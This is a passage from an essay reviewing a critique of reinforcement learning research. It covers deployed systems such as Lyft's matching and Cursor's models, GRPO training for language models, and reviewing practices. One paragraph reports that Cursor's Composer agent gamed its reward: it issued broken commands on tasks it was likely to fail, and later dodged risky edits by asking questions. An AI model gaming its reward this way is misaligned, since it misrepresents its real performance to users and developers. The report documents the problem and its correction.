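Here r is the expected fare, p the chance of a cancellation, d the length of the trip and s′ the state at the destination. If we ignore discounting and cancellations, a $45 trip for the Oakland driver to a place where V is $200 has an advantage of 45 + 200 − 225 = $20. A $55 trip to a place where V is $160 has an advantage of −$10, so the cheaper trip is the better match.

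After each match, the system moves its estimate of the starting state's value slightly towards the fare plus the discounted value of the destination. When drivers wait without work, the estimate for their location falls. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above those of the previous week.

This method is an approximate version of value iteration, a classic algorithm for Markov decision processes. Value iteration's guarantees don't apply here because they require known probabilities and unchanging conditions, and Lyft had neither. The method still uses the same idea and a modified version of the table of values, with numbers for city zones, time slots and vehicle types. Azagirre and colleagues considered neural networks but rejected them as not transparent enough for such a critical component. They chose interpretability over the methods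 that dominate benchmark research, much as Mannor and Tamar would advise.

Testing was the hardest part. Lyft couldn't give the new system to half its users, because both halves would share the same drivers and an improvement for one half would also affect the other. It had to switch the algorithm on and off for everyone in a region and compare the periods. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so the periods had to be longer than four hours. The experiment ran for a month.

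Requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13 per cent, and passenger cancellations fell by 3 per cent. The company estimated that it gained more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. The project began in early 2020 and went live everywhere in late 2021, over a year before Mannor and Tamar wrote that "at present, RL is uneconomical to deploy".

Azagirre and colleagues don't report what the project cost. If all 18 authors had worked on nothing else for two years, at an assumed $400,000 per person per year, it would have cost $14.4 million. The estimated gain is in revenue, not profit, and comes from Lyft's own model, but the project very probably paid for itself.

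Mannor and Tamar's claim was therefore false as a universal statement, but it is more defensible as a generalisation. Lyft could spread the cost over hundreds of millions of rides a year, and even its own team wrote in 2023 that RL systems that learn during use were mostly confined to games, simulations and fairly low-risk applications.

Castro lists ten examples of deployed RL, including Lyft, Amazon's inventory management, Siemens gas turbines and a project to steer stratospheric balloons that is no longer active. Most, if not all, needed a team of RL experts, which is a serious expense for any smaller company. The need for experts supports the complaint about engineering effort, even for projects that succeeded.

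### Agents that keep learning

Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developer trains it on users' reactions. Rolling out a new version and collecting data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers saw far fewer bad ones.

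Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, use Lyft and Cursor Tab as examples for the field to follow. Most developers train a policy, freeze it and retrain it when its performance drops. Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep learning whenever it still receives a reliable reward after release and its world is too complex to master in advance. Conditions and goals change, new situations arise, and the agent's own actions alter its world. For example, when Lyft sends a driver across town, it changes which matches are possible next.

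Mannor and Tamar consider the objection that a frozen policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly and catalogue its failures before release. They reply that a frozen policy may become unsafe as the world changes, and that relying on people to step in is also risky. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the agent misbehaves.

The reply shows that freezing a policy doesn't keep it safe forever, but not that continually updating it is safer. Continual updates also make testability harder to achieve, because engineers have to repeat their tests for each one. Cursor repeats its tests this way for Composer, its coding agent, which can receive a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), say that each version must first pass a set of evaluations.

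Even so, Composer learned to exploit its reward. The team had been discarding examples in which it issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid the penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. The engineers corrected the reward both times. Programmers can tolerate such a fault for a while, but in the hospitals and power grids on Mannor's list, it could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

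## The proposed remedies and what became of them

Researchers sometimes call the generalist agent view "RL first" and deployable RL, which starts from a concrete problem, "RL second". Mannor and Tamar aimed their remedies at deployable RL because they thought it could achieve concrete benefits, while generalist agents were still at an early stage.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model trained partly by RL on human preferences, a month before the date on Mannor and Tamar's essay, which doesn't mention it. Later in 2023, Gilbert and a co-author wrote in *Three seasons of RL* that people who had once treated RL as a metaphor for general intelligence now accepted it as a tool for improving language models.

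### RL for language models

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a model that it had already pretrained, meaning that the model had learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. DeepSeek then applied RL directly to this model to make a version called R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the rewards came from simple rules that checked, for example, whether the answer matched the known one, the code worked and the response had the right format.

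The algorithm, GRPO, makes the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

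R1-Zero therefore needed a model that sometimes gave correct answers and a rule for identifying them. People disagree about whether the model or the rule mattered more.

RL agents had mastered one domain at a time without carrying anything over to the next. In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao argues that they lacked priors, the common sense and knowledge of language that pretraining supplies. Yao suggests that these priors may matter more than the RL algorithm or the environment, even though they can come from training unrelated to RL.

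Other sources emphasize the reward. The Stanford lecture slides *Frontiers & open problems in deep RL* list games, mathematical reasoning and coding under "No problem" and treat tasks with missing or very late rewards as the difficult ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that RL for long tasks can stall or collapse when rewards are sparse and hard to verify. Even a reward that looks checkable can mislead. For example, an agent that searches an outdated copy of the web can earn full marks for an outdated fact. Lyft and Cursor Tab are also consistent with this view, since both receive a usable reward after release, which Behdin and colleagues call "measurable" deployment.

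Pretraining explains the timing of RL's success better than the reward does. Researchers could check sums and run code long before 2015, but RL couldn't do much with rewards based on those checks until it had a model that already produced some correct answers. The reward better explains which tasks RL then succeeded on. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote poorly and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek first collected thousands of example conversations. It then ran RL with rule-based rewards, trained the model on about 800,000 selected samples, and finally used RL with learned preferences to make it more helpful and harmless. Work on tasks without checkable answers continues, for example in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026).

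Mannor and Tamar underestimated how soon general training would produce useful results. But the generality came from predicting text, not from training RL agents on diverse tasks, so "RL first" in their sense didn't succeed either. Mathematics and code also fit their demand for problems with measurable progress rather well.

Outside language, generalist agents have been more useful than "early stage" suggests. By December 2023, *Harnessing Pre-trained Generalist Agents for Software Engineering Tasks* had found that pretrained generalists, after some further training, produced shorter schedules than specialists on a set of scheduling problems. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a drone policy trained to fly many tracks was 14.5 per cent slower than policies trained for a single track. But with further training on one track, it recorded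 lower lap times than a specialist and needed only 23 per cent as many training iterations. A generalist that makes specialised systems easier to build is very close to the "useful component" that the generalist camp had hoped for. Physical agents still face the old obstacles. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the real world may offer neither attempts that an agent can easily restart nor an accurate simulator.

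### Challenges and the rules around them

Mannor and Tamar's central remedy is to replace benchmarks, which researchers use to compare algorithms, with challenges, which they sponsor because they want the problem solved. Progress on a challenge has real-world value even if the method that achieves it isn't RL.

Oddly, Mannor and Tamar also say that the problem can be "real or not". Presumably they would accept an artificial problem if solving it helped with real ones, but many problems could qualify on that basis. NeurIPS 2023 hosted a Robot Air Hockey Challenge, which aimed at robust, reliable and safe learning for real robots. A talk there, *Making Real-World Reinforcement Learning Practical*, discussed unclear reward functions and environments that can't be reset at will. These are real obstacles, but a robot that plays air hockey has little practical use. The competition is valuable if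 its methods work elsewhere, and people defend Atari benchmarks with the same argument.

The other proposals are meant to make challenges worth a researcher's time:

- **Credit.** A new kind of paper, the "contributed challenge", would count as an important contribution. It would need code, a scoreboard, a community and a quantifiable measure of progress that people accept as real.
- **Publication.** The main criterion for publishing work on a challenge would be measurable progress. Authors could report positive or negative results, but would have to explain the limitations of their method.
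- **Weight classes.** Authors would report the computing power available to them during development, so that readers don't compare a student's result directly with a large company's.
- **Theory.** Theorists would tie each model or algorithm to a specific challenge and also study life-cycle problems, such as how to collect data, find bugs and notice declining performance.
- **Design patterns.** Researchers would look for reusable outlines of solutions, as software engineers do, including ways to make a system easier to test and debug.

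Researchers could already get some credit for building test problems. NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, now called Evaluations & Datasets (NeurIPS, 2026). SustainDC, a suite of simulated data-centre control problems, appeared in that track in 2024.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, makes a similar recommendation about theory. It divides practical RL into learning during deployment, analysing the data between deployments, and redesigning the system for the next one. Statisticians would then have to work on replicability and valid inference as well as regret. An operator who changes the algorithm every few months needs to know whether the last change helped, and she can't learn that from a regret bound.

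### A hypothetical challenge

Mannor and Tamar don't describe a complete challenge, so the example here is invented. Suppose a town's heating company and a university want to reduce the gas used in 200 blocks of flats. Entries are scored on the percentage of gas they save compared with the present controller, adjusted for the weather, and an entry fails if any flat spends more than two hours a month below 20°C. The company's engineers chose that limit because they answer the complaints. Teams may use RL, classical control or a better thermostat rule.

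The sponsors publish three years of logs, a simulator and a scoreboard, and each winter they test the best entries in twenty real buildings. Every team reports its failures, the engineering hours it spent and its total computing, including the runs used for tuning. If two teams each save 5 per cent, readers can see that one used 50 hours on a graphics processor and the other used 50,000.

A theorist could work out how many cold days of data the company needs to tell a worn boiler from a bad policy. Someone else could contribute a design pattern, such as a monitor that returns control to the old system when indoor temperatures drift, and describe it generally enough that a waterworks could use it too.

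The system also has to save more than it costs. If the buildings use 10 million kilowatt-hours of gas a winter at 8 cents each, a 5 per cent saving is worth €40,000 a winter. If an engineer paid €80,000 a year takes a year to install the system, it would pay for itself after two winters, assuming maintenance cost nothing. A small improvement in the algorithm would matter less to the company than halving the installation time.

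Mannor and Tamar ask readers to contribute challenges like this one, working with people who know the application. Industrial laboratories are well placed to start, and the RL expert's job is to explain what is feasible. Mannor and Tamar also ask researchers to frame their own work around real problems, and reviewers to ask how a paper brings the field closer to real-world impact. They suggest that senior reviewers consider instructing others to judge papers that way.

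### How a challenge becomes a benchmark

The heating challenge has a simulator and a scoreboard, much as Gym did when Brockman and colleagues launched it with a website for sharing results and comparing algorithms. If the heating simulator assumes that all flats have the same insulation, a team can raise its score by exploiting that assumption. Trials in real buildings would reveal this, but they happen once a year, so a researcher whose conference deadline comes before the next trial will use the simulator.

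Language models have the same difficulty, even though people do want correct answers from them. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) warns that models tuned with RL can score highly on fixed tests and still be brittle, and recommends testing them under changed conditions and on altered questions.

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) offers a suite of six realistic tasks: running a dam, a lift, a battery in a small power grid, a robot that picks up objects, a currency-trading account and a town's water pumps. Several use real data. In the dam task, the agent decides each day how much water to release and is rewarded for meeting demand, avoiding overflow and keeping enough water in reserve. The lift task has a finite set of states, which gives theorists a recognisable problem they can study.

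The results are mixed, but they are more useful than another Atari score. PPO controlled the dam better than four simple rules over thirteen test years, although such rules are a weak comparison for a dam that has professional operators. In the power grid it earned more than the rules, but its results varied a lot. In currency trading, neither PPO nor DQN consistently beat holding one position.

Gym4ReaL is still a benchmark by Mannor and Tamar's definition. Salaorni and colleagues built it mainly to evaluate algorithms, kept Gymnasium's interface and chose the states, actions and rewards themselves. They warn that a strong score doesn't guarantee the same performance in deployment. They don't cite Mannor and Tamar's essay, so the suite is a parallel development rather than evidence of the essay's influence.

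Mannor and Tamar complain that conferences prefer massive experiments to new concepts, but making measurable progress the main criterion for publication would also work against new concepts, which often do badly at first. Someone who invents a better way to detect worn boilers may save no gas this winter, while a team that tunes last year's winning method may save another half per cent. Under that criterion, the team that tunes gets published. Mannor and Tamar welcome negative results, but these don't show measurable progress either, and they don't explain how a reviewer should weigh them.

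Weight classes based on computing power would help small teams, but pretrained models make it hard to assign a class. A student can download a model that cost a company millions to train and adapt it in an afternoon. Counting only the adaptation understates the computing power behind the result, while including the pretraining puts the student in the heavyweight class. The classes also don't account for skill in tuning, which was part of the original complaint.

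### Other ways to fix the field

Ling asks who would pay for challenges, and why more companies don't offer prizes if they want problems solved. Robotics companies can't afford to give robots away, and in medicine the owners of data and simulators presumably value them more than a faster solution. This is a good objection to the heating challenge, which requires the company to publish its logs and let strangers control its boilers in return for a possible €40,000 a year. Public funding might help, but Mannor and Tamar leave the question of money to the sponsors.

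Ling also defends basic research on algorithms. Ling accepts that RL converges slowly and that different problems need different algorithms, but doesn't consider this a reason to stop fundamental work. The history of GRPO supports this view. GRPO modifies PPO, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. The algorithm proved very useful in practice, although those benchmark scores had little practical value themselves. A reviewer who asked in 2017 how PPO brought the field closer to real-world impact would have had trouble predicting its use in training language models.

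Mannor and Tamar's reviewing advice would make such research harder to publish, though they don't propose to ban it. Ling would instead make it easier to use by releasing code and pretrained models and building demonstrations that people can try. Jordan and colleagues, like Castro, would also keep basic research but direct more of it towards explaining why algorithms work.

The Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC), first held in 2024, has put a competing idea about reviewing into practice. RLC's review instructions (2025) prioritise "rigorous methodology over perceived importance". A technical reviewer checks for errors but does not comment on novelty, significance or impact, which the organisers stress is intentional. A senior reviewer asks whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the work has an audience and what gap in knowledge it fills. An area chair then reads the paper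 and makes the decision.

The organisers' instructions to reviewers include many of Mannor and Tamar's complaints about rigour. Reviewers can treat it as a major error to claim that one method is significantly better based on five seeds with overlapping error bands, or to tune only the new method. The organisers describe claims to the best performance yet as "Rarely informative. Rarely true." They also tell reviewers not to reject a paper because its environments are too simple or too few. This removes much of the pressure to do well on popular benchmarks, but it doesn't require researchers to prove practical value.

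RLC's rule is the more tolerant of the two. A careful study of a toy problem could meet it but would struggle with a reviewer who asks about real-world impact. A report on heating one building for one winter could satisfy both, because RLC accepts that a single run can support a suitably modest claim. The weakness of RLC's rule is that it gives researchers no particular reason to move beyond toy problems.

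In 2024 RLC accepted 115 papers, about 40 per cent of submissions, and the organisers thought its decisions were at least as accurate as those under the usual system. But many technical reviews were poor at first, and the programme chairs spent so much effort improving them that they doubted the process could handle many more papers. They had also only begun to work out how to review software, which a contributed challenge would depend on.

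The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) comes closer to Mannor and Tamar's advice. In its *Instruction for Reviewers*, CoRL asks reviewers to value evidence from real robots highly and, when a paper has none, to consider whether they can still learn something credible about physical robots from it. Authors must include a limitations section, and reviewers should treat frankness there as a strength. CoRL doesn't attribute these rules to the essay.

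### Who took up the proposals

The essay has drawn little documented response. Ling's post is the only known written reply that addresses its argument directly. The work that most clearly builds on the essay is a survey by Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2024.

Mohan and colleagues cite Mannor and Tamar for dividing RL research into two camps, which they call generalisation and deployability, and for the idea of design patterns. They sort a decade of deep RL methods into seven patterns. For example, the abstraction pattern removes irrelevant detail from what the agent observes, the warehouse pattern stores policies or other knowledge for reuse, and the environment generation pattern creates new training situations. In a blog post, *Incorporating structure in deep reinforcement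 learning*, they combine several patterns in a simulated city taxi, using environment generation to prepare the taxi for different traffic and weather.

Mohan and colleagues took up this proposal but changed it. Mannor and Tamar wanted patterns that would help engineers test, debug and maintain a system. Mohan and colleagues' patterns build knowledge about a problem's structure into the learning process, to improve sample efficiency, generalisation, interpretability and safety. Of these goals, Mannor and Tamar thought the field overemphasised sample efficiency, and they left out safety.

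Work on life-cycle problems has grown around language models, though it has no known link to the essay. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) is named after the practice of operating RL systems, and it cites a way to reproduce and diagnose failures in RL training with fewer resources. Mannor has continued to do applied research. Nvidia's list of his 2025 papers includes one on an RL agent for video compression and another on designing image-generation pipelines.

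The workshop *Deployable RL: From Research to Practice*, held at RLC in August 2024, may reflect the essay's influence. Its title uses Mannor and Tamar's term, but its page doesn't credit the essay or name either of them as an organiser or speaker. The organisers observed that most attempts to apply RL never reach deployment and asked which methods were missing. The call for papers covered recommendations, industrial automation and healthcare, and the talks ranged from audio recommendations to turning pretrained models into deployable agents.

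Bill Zhu, who moderated the 2024 workshop's panel, had organised the 2023 workshop on production-ready RL with Mannor and others, according to AIhub. But people in this community had been meeting for years. The 2020 NeurIPS workshop *The Challenges of Real World Reinforcement Learning* set out to discuss and prioritise Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' nine challenges, and Tamar took part in its panel on theory and practice. Omer Gottesman sat on both that panel and the 2024 one. The organisers of the 2024 workshop may have borrowed the phrase "deployable RL" from the essay, but the essay isn't needed to explain their interest in the subject.
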